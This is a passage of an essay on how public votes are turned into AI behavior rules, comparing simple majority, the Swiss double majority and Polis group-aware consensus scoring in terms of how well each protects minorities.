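# Double majorities, signature thresholds and minority protection when public input sets rules for AI behavior

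## How public input becomes a rule for an AI model, and where minorities can lose

Companies that build AI models write documents stating how those models should behave, and since 2023 a few of them have asked the public for help. People respond with thousands of votes and comments that contradict one another, and someone has to combine these into one text. The obvious method is to include a proposal if more people want it than don't. But minorities can then lose repeatedly, including on matters that affect them more than anyone else.

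Political systems have ways to protect minorities. Switzerland, for instance, amends its constitution only when most voters and most cantons (its member states) agree, and citizens there can force a national vote by collecting enough signatures. Similar mechanisms might protect small groups when the public writes rules for AI, or they might just move the losses somewhere else.

### What a model specification is

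A model specification is a document that states how an AI model should behave, which the developer uses to train or evaluate the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defines that document as a detailed description of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) counts only these two developers as publishing a stand-alone document of this kind. It excludes Google's app guidelines, Meta's acceptable-use policy and the standing instructions that xAI gives its models.

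Anthropic's document mostly explains the reasons behind its values, and keeps firm prohibitions for a few high-stakes cases. OpenAI's reads more like case law, with sample prompts and examples of good and bad answers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also sorts its contents by how easily others can override them. Users and the outside developers who build on the model cannot override hard rules, but they can override the much larger set of ordinary rules, which OpenAI calls "defaults".

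Whether users can override a rule matters a good deal to minorities. If the Model Spec told the assistant to answer in the standard language, a dialect speaker could get around an overridable rule with one instruction, but could not get around a hard rule. OpenAI keeps hard rules mostly for catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegality, so a rule about language would presumably be overridable. This would give dialect speakers some protection, but less than it seems, because many people never change a setting. OpenAI concedes in *Collective alignment* (2025) that a model's defaults are powerful.

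### Five stages from the public to the model

The organizers of a public input process choose participants, collect proposals and aggregate votes, and then the developer adopts a text and trains a model on it. A group can lose at any of these five stages. The most detailed public account of this process is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), in which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report an experiment they ran in 2023. About 1,000 Americans wrote and voted on principles for an Anthropic model.

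The choice of participants determines who can object later. Huang and colleagues recruited a sample that matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which the survey company's tools did not track. They also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. OpenAI's 2025 survey reached people in 19 countries but required all of them to read English. Even a representative sample of 1,000 will include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of a country, which is hardly enough to learn what the group thinks.

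The next step is collecting proposals. In the 2023 experiment, the researchers supplied 21 example statements, participants contributed 1,127, and moderation left 275 to vote on. The moderators removed duplicates and nonsense, along with hateful, irrelevant or incomprehensible statements, but rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, on the grounds that the model had no means of doing so. This moderation was sensible, but it also let a few people decide what the public could vote on.

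An aggregation rule then combines people's votes or rankings into one result. The most familiar rule is simple majority. Huang and colleagues used a score that favors statements with support across opinion groups, which are sets of participants whom an algorithm grouped because they voted alike. They then merged similar statements and reworded them by hand, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

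The developer must still approve the result of the vote before it governs a product. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from several departments approves the final version. After the 2025 survey, the company adopted some of the changes suggested by the public's answers, deferred others and set some aside. Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, carried the political scientist Andy Hall's objection that the document isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it.

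The last step is training. In the 2023 experiment's method, which Anthropic calls Constitutional AI, a model writes two answers to a prompt, a model picks the one that better fits a principle from the list, and the developer trains on those picks. Anthropic now also has Claude use the constitution to generate example conversations and rank possible answers for training later models. A written rule therefore affects users only through many training examples, and some of it is lost in the process. OpenAI says its models do not fully match its text because training can lag behind updates to the text or teach something inconsistent with it, and because no training process covers every situation in real use. Training could plausibly miss a dialect with few speakers, so a minority could win its vote and notice no difference in the model's behavior.

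### Simple majority and May's theorem

A single invented case lets us compare the devices. A thousand participants vote on the proposed rule "the assistant should always answer in the standard language." Group A has 700 members who speak the standard language, and group B has 300 who speak a dialect. 95% of group A and 40% of group B vote yes, and everyone else votes no.

| | Members | Yes | No | Share in favor |
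|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 | 665 | 35 | 95% |
| Group B (dialect speakers) | 300 | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| All participants | 1,000 | 785 | 215 | 78.5% |

Under simple majority voting, a proposal passes if more people vote for it than against it. This one passes easily, although most dialect speakers reject it. Even if all 300 people in group B had turned out and voted no, the rule would still have won by 665 to 335.

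There is a serious argument for letting that result stand. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule gives a definite result for every possible combination of votes, counting a tie as a result.
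- It treats all voters alike, so that only the number of votes matters and never who cast them (anonymity).
- It treats both options alike, so that if every voter switched sides the result would switch too (neutrality).
- It responds to voters in the right direction: if an option is tied or ahead and somebody moves toward it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the vote totals count. If the totals are equal and every voter switches sides, the totals don't change, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse when everyone switches. Only a tie satisfies both requirements. Positive responsiveness then means that one extra vote breaks the tie and each further vote for the leading side keeps it ahead, so the rule must be simple majority.

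Under May's theorem, any rule other than simple majority for choosing between two options breaks at least one condition, so protective devices can be compared by which conditions they break. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen 2009) gives an example for each condition. Requiring two thirds for one option breaks neutrality, since the other option can win with far fewer votes. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity. Requiring unanimity for either option breaks positive responsiveness, because a tie can remain after many voters change their minds. A Swiss-style double majority breaks both anonymity and neutrality. Suppose the language rule also needed a majority within group B. Thirty-one more yes votes would then be enough to pass it if they came from dialect speakers in group B, but not if they came from group A.

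Giving up a condition is not necessarily wrong. Treating the two options unequally can be reasonable when there is a presumption in favor of one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. Someone who wants to protect dialect speakers could argue for a similar presumption against rules that restrict how people may use the assistant. But they would need to justify that presumption separately, and the people who lose by it are entitled to hear the justification.

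The theorem also applies less widely than its reputation suggests. May thought that choices among many options reduce to choices between pairs. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected, in a passage Hansen quotes, that this holds only if the group's pairwise choices form a consistent order. Arrow added that with three or more options, many other methods, such as plurality voting, meet all of May's conditions. The theorem fits a yes-or-no vote on one statement well, but not a choice among five rival wordings of the language rule.

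### Which minority, and how it loses

"Minority" can mean several things, and the devices differ in which kinds they can detect. A territorial minority lives in a particular place, like the population of a small Swiss canton. A demographic minority shares a trait such as age or first language. An opinion-based minority consists of people who vote alike, whatever else they have in common. A minority can also be the people whom a particular rule affects more than others, who may have nothing else in common.

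These groups only partly overlap, even in a simple case. Group B is a demographic minority, and also a territorial one if the dialect belongs to a single region. The dissenting group, those who share an objection to the rule but are too few to defeat it by simple majority, is the 215 who voted no. It includes 35 members of group A and leaves out the 120 dialect speakers who liked the proposal. The people most affected might be a still smaller group, such as those who cannot comfortably read the standard language. Organizers who want to give "the minority" a veto have to choose one of these groups and need data on it. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down their results by demographic group, to protect privacy and because they did not want to claim to speak for anyone.

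## The Swiss double majority and whom it has protected

A double majority requires the consent of particular groups, so someone has to define those groups. In Switzerland they are the 26 cantons, and voters belong to the one where they live. This avoids any argument about who counts as a minority, but it also means the rule mostly helps groups whose members live near one another. The Swiss record gives a fairly good idea of whom this leaves out.

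### How a canton's vote counts

Article 142 of the *Federal Constitution of 18 April 1999 of the Swiss Confederation* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1999) sets out the procedure in four short paragraphs. Some proposals need only a majority of the people who vote, while others also need a majority of cantons. The popular vote in a canton determines that canton's position, and the cantonal government has no say. If most voters in Bern say yes, Bern counts as a yes, regardless of the margin.

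Twenty cantons have one vote each. The other six (Obwalden, Nidwalden, Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden) have half a vote each, because each was historically half of a larger canton. The total is 23, so a proposal needs at least 12 votes to pass and fails if the cantons tie at 11½ each.

A change to an ordinary law needs only a popular majority, according to ch.ch, the Swiss authorities' information site for citizens. Every constitutional amendment needs both majorities, whether it comes from parliament or a citizens' initiative. Article 140 also requires both in a few other cases, such as joining a supranational community or an organization for collective security. Switzerland has no turnout quorum (a minimum turnout for a vote to count), so both majorities are based only on the people who vote.

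The cantons can stop a proposal but can never carry one. In 2016 an initiative to end a tax disadvantage for married couples won 16½ of the 23 cantonal votes and still failed, because only 49.2% of voters supported it. (The Federal Court later annulled that vote, since the government had given voters wrong figures.)

### The bargain of 1848

Modern Switzerland came out of a short civil war in 1847, in which the liberal and radical cantons, most of them Protestant, defeated an alliance of Catholic conservative cantons called the Sonderbund. The winners founded a federal state a year later. The defeated cantons were part of it and had good reason to expect that the majority would outvote them on schools, the church and much else. Swissinfo's *Switzerland is not unique in its double majority system* traces the cantonal majority to that fear. In Swissinfo's *Reconciling majority and minority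 interests*, the political scientist Wolf Linder describes it as a compromise that the small cantons wanted before they would join.

The Catholic cantons did not get a veto, though. The seven members of the defeated alliance had somewhat less than a fifth of the population but 7 of the 22 cantonal votes at the time. That gave them more weight than their population alone would have, but blocking an amendment took 11 votes, so they still needed allies.

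Territory was a reasonable stand-in for religion in protecting Catholic conservatives, because most of them lived in cantons where they were the majority. The cantonal vote did not protect a Catholic in Zurich, and a Protestant in Lucerne was arguably worse off, since Lucerne's vote would usually go to the other side.

### How few voters can block a proposal

The cantons have grown at very different rates since then. According to Swissinfo, Appenzell Innerrhoden had 11,270 inhabitants in 1850 and 15,720 in 2010, while Zurich went from 250,700 to 1,373,100. To compare the weight of one person in each, divide the canton's vote by its population:

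- Appenzell Innerrhoden in 2010: 0.5 ÷ 15,720, or about 3.2 cantonal votes per 100,000 people.
- Zurich in 2010: 1 ÷ 1,373,100, or about 0.07 per 100,000 people.

The ratio is about 44 to 1, compared with about 11 to 1 for 1850 by the same calculation. Swissinfo puts the recent figure between 35 and 44, depending on the method, and the 1850 figure at eight. On either set of figures, the inequality has grown roughly fourfold, although nobody voted for the increase. The double majority falls far short of May's anonymity condition, under which it never matters who cast a vote.

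Blocking an amendment takes 11½ cantonal votes. At the end of 2010, the least populous cantons with that many votes between them were nine full cantons (Uri, Glarus, Jura, Schaffhausen, Zug, Schwyz, Neuchâtel, Graubünden and Thurgau) and five of the cantons with half a vote each (all but Basel-Landschaft). About 1.42 million people lived there, 18% of the country's 7.87 million. Half the voters in each of those cantons would be enough, so if turnout and the share of residents with a vote were the same everywhere, 9% of voters could block an amendment that the other 91% supported.

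The 9% figure is a limit on what the rule permits, and nothing like it has happened or is likely to. The calculation assumes an exact tie in all 14 cantons and no opposition anywhere else. It also puts Jura, Neuchâtel and Basel-Stadt on the same side as Schwyz and Appenzell, though in practice the two groups vote against each other.

The running example shows how much a double majority's protection of a minority depends on regional boundaries. The standard-language rule won easily overall, although only 40% of the 300 dialect speakers supported it. Suppose the thousand participants live in five regions, and the rule needs a majority in at least three.

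| Where the 300 dialect speakers live | Regions for | Regions against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all five regions | 5 | 0 | Adopted |
| Together in one region of 300 | 4 | 1 | Adopted |
| In three small regions of 100 each | 2 | 3 | Rejected |

The people and their votes are the same in each row. The dialect speakers are protected only if they live together and the boundaries split them into several units, each with a vote that counts as much as a bigger region's. The small Swiss cantons have this advantage because their borders already existed.

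### The proposals that won the people and lost the cantons

Swissinfo counted nine cases between 1848 and March 2013, out of 585 national votes, in which most voters said yes but the cantons said no. Many of those votes did not require a cantonal majority, so the rate is higher among those that did. A tenth case followed in 2020, and there were no others up to February 2025. The first two cases came in 1866 and 1955, and the other eight have come since 1970. In one of those eight, a 1975 vote on a constitutional article about economic policy, the cantons tied 11 to 11.

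The tenth was the responsible business initiative, which would have made Swiss-based companies liable for human rights and environmental abuses in their operations abroad. On 29 November 2020, 50.7% of voters supported it, a lead of about 37,500 votes according to Swissinfo, but only 8½ cantons did. It was the first citizens' initiative since 1955 to win a majority of voters but not of cantons. Parliament had drafted the other eight blocked proposals, and several had broad support there. The government and both chambers backed the 2013 article on family policy, for instance, as did 54.3% of voters.

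A count of ten probably understates the effect, because vote results don't show how the rule changes proposals beforehand. Drafters know that an amendment has to win over the smaller cantons, so they weaken some proposals before the vote and never submit others.

The same cantons tend to win. In the nine cases up to 2013, Schwyz, Aargau and both Appenzells always won, and Zurich always lost. Aargau is one of the largest cantons, so this isn't purely a matter of size. The losers included most of the country's linguistic minorities. French-speaking Jura has lost every time since it became a canton in 1979, while French-speaking Neuchâtel and Italian-speaking Ticino lost in eight of the nine cases. Linder counts French speakers among the minorities that federalism was meant to protect. But the cantons with a French-speaking majority have six votes and Ticino has one, far short of the 11½ needed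 to block anything, and other cantons have blocked them instead.

Reformers have suggested giving large cantons three votes, medium ones two and small ones one, or passing any proposal that wins more than 55% of the popular vote. The 55% rule would have changed very little, since only one of the ten blocked proposals, a 1970 reform of federal finances, got above that threshold. Both ideas need a constitutional amendment, and so the consent of the cantons that would lose influence. An organizer who gave groups fixed weights in a vote on a model specification would face the same problem in a few years, and would do well to decide how the weights will change before anyone knows who gains.

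### The dispute over the EU treaties

Switzerland is outside the European Union and deals with it through bilateral treaties. A new package, known as Bilaterals III, would update the existing agreements on matters such as free movement of people, transport and technical barriers to trade. A popular vote is expected in 2027 at the earliest. The dispute is over whether the treaties also need a majority of the cantons, a requirement that could easily decide the outcome.

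In August 2026, the Swiss government repeated that the EU treaties do not need a majority of cantons, because the constitution provides for an optional referendum on such a package, decided by a simple popular majority (Südostschweiz, *Bundesrat will weiterhin kein Ständemehr für EU-Verträge*, 2026). It also rejected a proposal to add a transitional provision on the treaties to the constitution, which would have required a majority of cantons by another route. In *Should a double majority be introduced for Swiss-EU agreements?* (Sánchez, 2025), the lawyer Dominik Elser debates an opponent and argues that Article 140 lists all the cases that require a double majority, and that treaties of this type are not among them. Elser's position has a precedent in 2012, when three quarters of voters, and every canton, rejected an initiative that would have sent more treaties to a mandatory vote.

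The political institutions committee of the National Council, parliament's lower house, considers a double majority justified by the "importance and constitutional nature" of the package of Swiss–EU treaties, according to Swissinfo's *Committee calls for double-majority approval of Swiss–EU accords*. That is a reasonable position if the treaties would change how Swiss law is made. But there is no agreed test for this, and people's views on the procedure match their views on the EU suspiciously well. The political scientist Adrian Vatter, whom Swissinfo quotes, calls it a political question more than a legal one, and says the cantonal majority is about "protecting the small, more conservative cantons".

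*Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III* (Kleinschmidt, 2026) reports calculations that the treaties would need close to 58% of the popular vote if they also required a majority of cantons. Below that, the cantonal result would be tight. This figure is an estimate based on how votes would be distributed across the cantons, not a legal threshold. Past votes make it plausible. Vatter points out that the 2005 agreements on border controls and asylum, which 54.6% of voters approved, would have failed if they had needed a majority of cantons. Membership of the European Economic Area did need one in 1992, and it won just under half of the popular vote but only 7 of 23 cantonal votes.

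Two polls from June 2026 fall on either side of the estimated vote share needed to win a majority of cantons. *New poll* (2026), from economiesuisse, a business federation that favors the treaties, found that 59% supported stabilizing and developing relations with the EU through the package. Bloomberg's *Swiss Lean in Favor of EU Deal After Dismissing Population Cap* reported a survey for the newspaper group Tamedia in which 46% were in favor or leaning that way and 40% were against. Excluding the undecided, about 53.5% in the second poll were in favor. That share would win the popular vote but, if the calculations are right, would probably not win a majority of cantons.

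The Council of States, parliament's upper house, voted for the double majority on 30 September 2026, by 23 to 17 with three abstentions, according to the wire report *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden* (2026). Each full canton has two seats in that chamber and each half-canton one, so the small cantons have the same advantage there as in the cantonal count. In the National Council, where seats follow population, two committees reached opposite conclusions in November, according to Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026). The political institutions committee voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum, and two days later the foreign affairs committee voted 15 to 10 for an optional one. Südostschweiz's *Nationalrat will neue Verträge mit EU im Detail beraten* reports that the full chamber voted 120 to 70 on 7 December to go ahead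 with a detailed debate, but it had not yet decided on the double majority.

This is hard to describe as protecting minorities in general. Conzett (2026) notes in *Weshalb die Westschweiz über das Ständemehr entscheiden könnte* that French-speaking Switzerland largely supports the treaties. If the treaties win the popular vote but lose the cantons, a territorial minority will have blocked what a linguistic minority wanted.

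### How Swiss majorities have treated minorities

The double majority worked as designed in November 2009, but it did not protect Muslims from a constitutional ban on building minarets. Muslims are the obvious test of the rule, since they live all over the country and few people claim that the cantonal majority represents them. Switzerland had four minarets at the time, and about one resident in twenty was Muslim. The government and parliament advised against the ban, but 57.5% of voters approved it. Opponents needed 11½ cantonal votes to stop it and got 3½.

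In recent votes the cantons have been easier to win for proposals that restrict immigrants or Muslims than for several socially liberal ones:

| Proposal | Year | Share of voters in favor | Cantonal votes for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on minarets | 2009 | 57.5% | 19½ to 3½ | Adopted |
| Deportation of foreign criminals | 2010 | 52.3% | 17½ to 5½ | Adopted |
| Article on family policy | 2013 | 54.3% | 10 to 13 | Rejected |
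| Limits on immigration | 2014 | 50.3% | 14½ to 8½ | Adopted |
| Easier naturalization for the third generation | 2017 | 60.4% | 17 to 6 | Adopted |
| Responsible business | 2020 | 50.7% | 8½ to 14½ | Rejected |
| Ban on full face coverings | 2021 | 51.2% | 18½ to 4½ | Adopted |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison. The votes were held a little over three months apart, and their results differed by half a percentage point among voters but by ten cantons. A rule that gives extra weight to small, conservative cantons will protect what those cantons care about, which usually does not include foreigners' rights.

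The double majority once came close to protecting a scattered minority. In 1893, Swiss voters approved the first modern initiative, a ban on slaughtering animals without first stunning them, which was widely understood as a measure against Jews. It won 60% of the popular vote but only 11½ of the 22 cantons, and would have failed if one more half-canton had voted no. Territorial groups can protect such a minority when enough of them happen to sympathize with it, but the minority cannot count on that.

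Votes on citizenship give more direct evidence of how majorities treat outsiders. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities let residents decide by secret ballot whether individual foreigners could become citizens. Before the vote, residents received a leaflet describing each applicant's origin, job, education and degree of integration. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) matched these leaflets with the results for about 2,400 applicants in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. Because the researchers had the same information as the voters, they could compare applicants who differed on paper only in where they came from. Origin mattered more than anything else, including language skills and economic credentials. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from richer northern and western European countries.

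In 2003 the Federal Court ruled against secret ballots on naturalization applications, partly because they cannot give an applicant reasons for a rejection, and many municipalities had to hand the decision to elected politicians. A second study, *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2019), followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and compared naturalization rates before and after the switch. Rates rose by about 60% once politicians decided, with larger increases for more marginalized groups and in places where voters were more xenophobic. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute the rise to the fact that councils, unlike voters, have to justify a refusal and may have to defend it in court.

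These were local votes by simple majority, so they provide little direct evidence about the double majority. But they suggest that a duty to give reasons can protect an unpopular group more than a second count of the same kind of votes. This seems relevant to designing a public process for an AI model, where a few hundred people may vote on how the assistant should talk about a group that none of them belongs to.

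In *Mehrheitstyrannei durch Volksentscheide?*, Adrian Vatter and Deniz Danaci (2010) examined national and cantonal votes on minority rights between 1960 and 2007. The results depended heavily on which minority was involved. Voters were reluctant to extend the rights of groups they saw as outsiders, such as foreigners and Muslims, and treated better-integrated groups more generously.

The economists Bruno Frey and Lorenz Goette are more optimistic. In *Does the Popular Vote Destroy Civil Rights?* (1998), they found that the majority usually sided with civil rights in Swiss votes on the subject since 1970. They were responding to research on the United States, where voters had approved most measures that restricted minorities. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a civil rights vote and partly due to timing, since the study predates the bans on minarets and face coverings.

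Later votes offer evidence for both sides. In 2021, 64% of voters approved marriage for same-sex couples, an ordinary law that did not need a majority of the cantons. In June 2026, 55% rejected an initiative to cap the population, which would have led to the suspension of free movement with the EU. Social Europe's *Switzerland Votes Down a Xenophobic Initiative* (2026) credits a campaign by trade unions and left-wing parties. Foreign workers kept their position because most voters sided with them. In 2002, an initiative to tighten asylum rules won a majority of the cantons but lost the popular vote by a few thousand ballots, so the popular majority protected asylum seekers from the cantonal one.

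### Minorities that need a change

A double majority can protect minorities by stopping bad proposals. But many minorities are disadvantaged by the existing rules and need a proposal to pass, which is harder when it must win two majorities instead of one.

The clearest case is the June 1994 vote on Parliament's amendment to make naturalization easier for young foreigners who had grown up in Switzerland. The amendment won 52.8% of the vote, but the cantons rejected it by 13 to 10. It would have passed under a simple majority. A narrower reform, for third-generation immigrants, passed in 2017, too late to help most people who had been 18 in 1994.

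Swiss women's suffrage is a more famous but less clear example. Women were not a numerical minority, but they could not vote on their own suffrage. In 1959 two thirds of the men who voted rejected the proposal and only three cantons approved it, so it would have failed under a simple majority too. In 1971 it passed with 66% of the vote and 15½ of the 22 cantons. The double majority did not decide either vote, but it required supporters to persuade men in enough cantons as well as win a national majority, which was already hard.

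Federalism further delayed women's suffrage in some cantons. The 1971 amendment gave women the vote at the national level but let each canton decide who could vote in cantonal matters. In Appenzell Innerrhoden, the men kept refusing to let women vote until the Federal Court overruled them in 1990. The Swiss system was built to protect small territorial groups such as Appenzell's voters, and for those 19 years it protected the men's power to exclude women.

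Australia has the best-known double majority outside Switzerland. Under section 128 of its constitution, an amendment that has passed parliament needs a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states. Votes from the territories count only toward the national total. In October 2023 Australians voted on whether to create an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice, a body that could make representations to parliament and the government on matters affecting Indigenous people. Indigenous Australians make up a little under 4% of the population. The proposal got 39.9% of the national vote and lost in every state.

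Again, a simple majority would have given the same result. The Voice was about 10 points short of a national majority, and no plausible aggregation rule for a yes-or-no vote would have passed it. But the referendum does show that requiring state majorities doesn't protect a minority that has no state of its own. Remote polling places with mainly Indigenous voters mostly recorded large majorities in favor, but Indigenous voters are a minority in every state and territory.

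The second majority has also mattered in other Australian votes. Swissinfo says it defeats around one in ten proposals, which fits the five of 45 that won the national vote but failed in the states. One of these, a 1977 proposal on the timing of elections, had 62% support nationally but carried only three states. An amendment that benefits a minority can still pass if hardly anyone opposes it. In 1967, more than 90% of voters, with majorities in all six states, approved the removal of two provisions that discriminated against Aboriginal people.

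The same reversal can happen in the running example. Suppose the assistant already answers in the standard language by default, and the dialect speakers propose that it reply in dialect to anyone who writes in dialect. The proposal gets 520 of 1,000 votes, with 260 from the 300 dialect speakers and 260 from the other 700 participants. If the dialect speakers all live in one region and the rest are spread evenly over the other four, the proposal wins its home region easily but gets 37% in each of the others. It fails by four regions to one, and the assistant keeps answering in the standard language.

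## Double majorities across opinion groups: the collective constitution experiment

A public consultation about an AI model has no cantons, so its organizers need another way to define groups. They could ask participants for their region, language or religion and require a majority in each group. But they would have to choose the categories first, and anyone whose category they forgot would have no protection against a simple majority. Alternatively, software can group people who voted alike across all the proposals, then check whether each group supports a particular rule.

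Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public control of technology, ran their 2023 experiment this way. It is probably the closest anyone has come to a double majority for AI rules. The researchers published their data and many of their judgment calls, so readers can work out fairly precisely whom the method protected.

### How Polis builds groups from votes

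The experiment used a modified version of Polis, an open-source web tool whose users write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Polis dates from 2012 and became known when facilitators in Taiwan used it to consult the public on how to regulate Uber. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool works.

The software starts with a table with one row per participant and one column per statement. An "agree" is +1, a "disagree" is −1 and a "pass" is 0. Many cells are empty because few people vote on every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It ignores participants who voted on fewer than seven statements.

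Polis then maps the participants using principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique. This finds the combination of statements on which participants differ most, then a second, uncorrelated combination that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. A participant's scores on these two combinations are their coordinates, so people who vote alike end up close together. Those who cast few votes would all land near the middle because most of their row consists of averages, so Polis multiplies their distance from the center by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

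K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. The algorithm places a chosen number of centers on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest center, and moves each center to the average position of its members. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and keeps the number with the highest silhouette coefficient, which measures how close people are to their own group compared with the nearest other group.

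In Taiwan's Uber consultation, 1,238 participants remained after filtering, and Polis found one group in favor of Uber and one against. The first dimension of the map captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. That did little harm in Taiwan, where one dispute dominated, but it could matter a lot to a minority with a narrow grievance. For example, if dialect speakers vote like everyone else on privacy, honesty and safety, voting differently on one statement about language is unlikely to put them in a group of their own.

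### The group-aware consensus score

Once Polis has its groups, it estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees with a given statement:

(members who agreed + 1) ÷ (members who voted + 2)

Group-aware consensus is the product of these estimates. With two groups, the score for a statement *s* is:

score(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

The score runs from 0 to 1. The added 1 and 2 set the score to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and keep the first few votes from pushing it close to 0 or 1. A pass counts as a vote, so passing lowers the score as much as disagreeing does.

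If Polis does put the 300 dialect speakers in one group and the other 700 participants in another, the standard-language rule scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. It also fails a strict double majority, because only 40% of group B supports it. A second rule with 60% support in group A and 55% in group B passes a double majority but scores only 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33.

| | Standard-language rule | Second rule |
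|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 95% | 60% |
| Support in group B | 40% | 55% |
| Support among all participants | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Strict double majority | Fails | Passes |
| Group-aware consensus | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Lower of the two groups' shares | 0.40 | 0.55 |

So the score ranks a rule that most dialect speakers reject above one that most of them accept. When the shares are multiplied, near-unanimity in one group can make up for opposition in the other, which a double majority never allows. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation from the nonprofit behind Polis, says that even a small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members are united against it. That is true when the group is nearly unanimous, but a group split 60 to 40 against a rule has much less effect.

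The last row of the table uses a different formula, which ranks the two rules in the opposite order. Both formulas are forms of bridging-based ranking, which favors items approved by people who usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports on a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls the lowest group share "max-min agreement" and describes it as perhaps the simplest approach. Community Notes on the social network X also uses bridging-based ranking. Roughly, it shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it as helpful. The lowest group share seems the better formula for protecting a minority from a rule it dislikes, because support from other groups cannot raise it.

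All these scores give groups equal weight whatever their size, as the Swiss count does with full cantons. In the example, one more "agree" from a dialect speaker raises the language rule's group-aware consensus between five and six times as much as one from group A.

### A thousand Americans and 275 statements

In the 2023 experiment, 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements, of which moderators kept 275. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The paper's figure of 34 doesn't fit its own totals. At about 38 votes each, a typical participant voted on about one statement in seven, and the software filled in the missing votes with averages.

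Polis found two groups in the raw data, with 708 and 386 members. The final groups were slightly different because the researchers then removed invalid participants. Huang and colleagues scored every statement by group-aware consensus, explicitly to guard against a tyranny of the majority, and had to choose a cutoff score.

The researchers chose the cut-off score for public statements by matching the length of the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models, which contained 95 distinct ideas by their count. They took the highest-scoring statements until these also contained 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They wanted to keep the two documents comparable and to avoid training problems, since nobody knew how the method would handle a much longer text. After they merged and reworded the statements, the public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

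Huang and colleagues say that there was no "true" reference point for the threshold. Still, it is odd that the number of ideas in a document written by Anthropic's staff determined how much opposition could block a public proposal. If the document had contained twice as many, statements with considerably more opposition would have passed.

### What a cut-off of 0.723 demanded

The cut-off was much stricter than a double majority. No group's share can exceed 1, so a product of 0.723 requires estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in each group, and that is enough only if the other group is unanimous. If the groups agree equally, each needs about 85%, because 0.85 × 0.85 is roughly 0.72. The language rule, with 95% support in group A, would have needed support from 76% of the dialect speakers, or 229 people, compared with 151 under a double majority.

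The Computational Democracy Project suggests that high-scoring options will tend to have 70 to 80% support in all groups. With two groups, such options score between 0.49 and 0.64, and the experiment would have rejected all of them.

The number of people needed to block a statement depended on where Polis had put them. Suppose that all 1,094 people in the raw data vote on a statement and that everyone outside the dissenting group agrees with it:

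| Where the dissenters are | Number needed to block the statement |
|---|---|
| All in the smaller group | 107 |
| Spread over both groups in proportion to size | 164 |
| All in the larger group | 197 |

A tenth of the participants could therefore block a statement if they all belonged to the smaller group. This is strong protection against unwanted rules, and nobody at Anthropic or the Collective Intelligence Project seems to have chosen its strength deliberately.

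The cut-off was also less precise than it looks. Each statement received about 139 votes on average, and if the two groups voted at the same rate, around 49 came from the smaller group. With so few votes, chance can easily move an estimate of 80% agreement by five points or more. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off, so chance probably decided whether some statements passed.

Participants agreed more than one might expect. The average score was 0.64, and scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. The researchers also calculated a polarization index, which is 1 minus the gap between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes. It is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the two sides tie. The median was 0.25, which corresponds to a split of about 87 to 13 if nobody passes.

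Some of that agreement may mean little. The public constitution includes principles that people are unlikely to oppose, such as preferring the response that is "most acceptable" or has "the most good qualities", and these take up space in the text even if they are empty. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested whether vaguer statements get higher bridging scores in four Polis datasets, using the lower of the two groups' agreement rates as the score. Vaguer statements did no better than precise ones, and in some of the datasets they did worse, so vagueness is probably not what wins broad support.

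### What the public constitution left out

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often describes what the model should do than what it should avoid.

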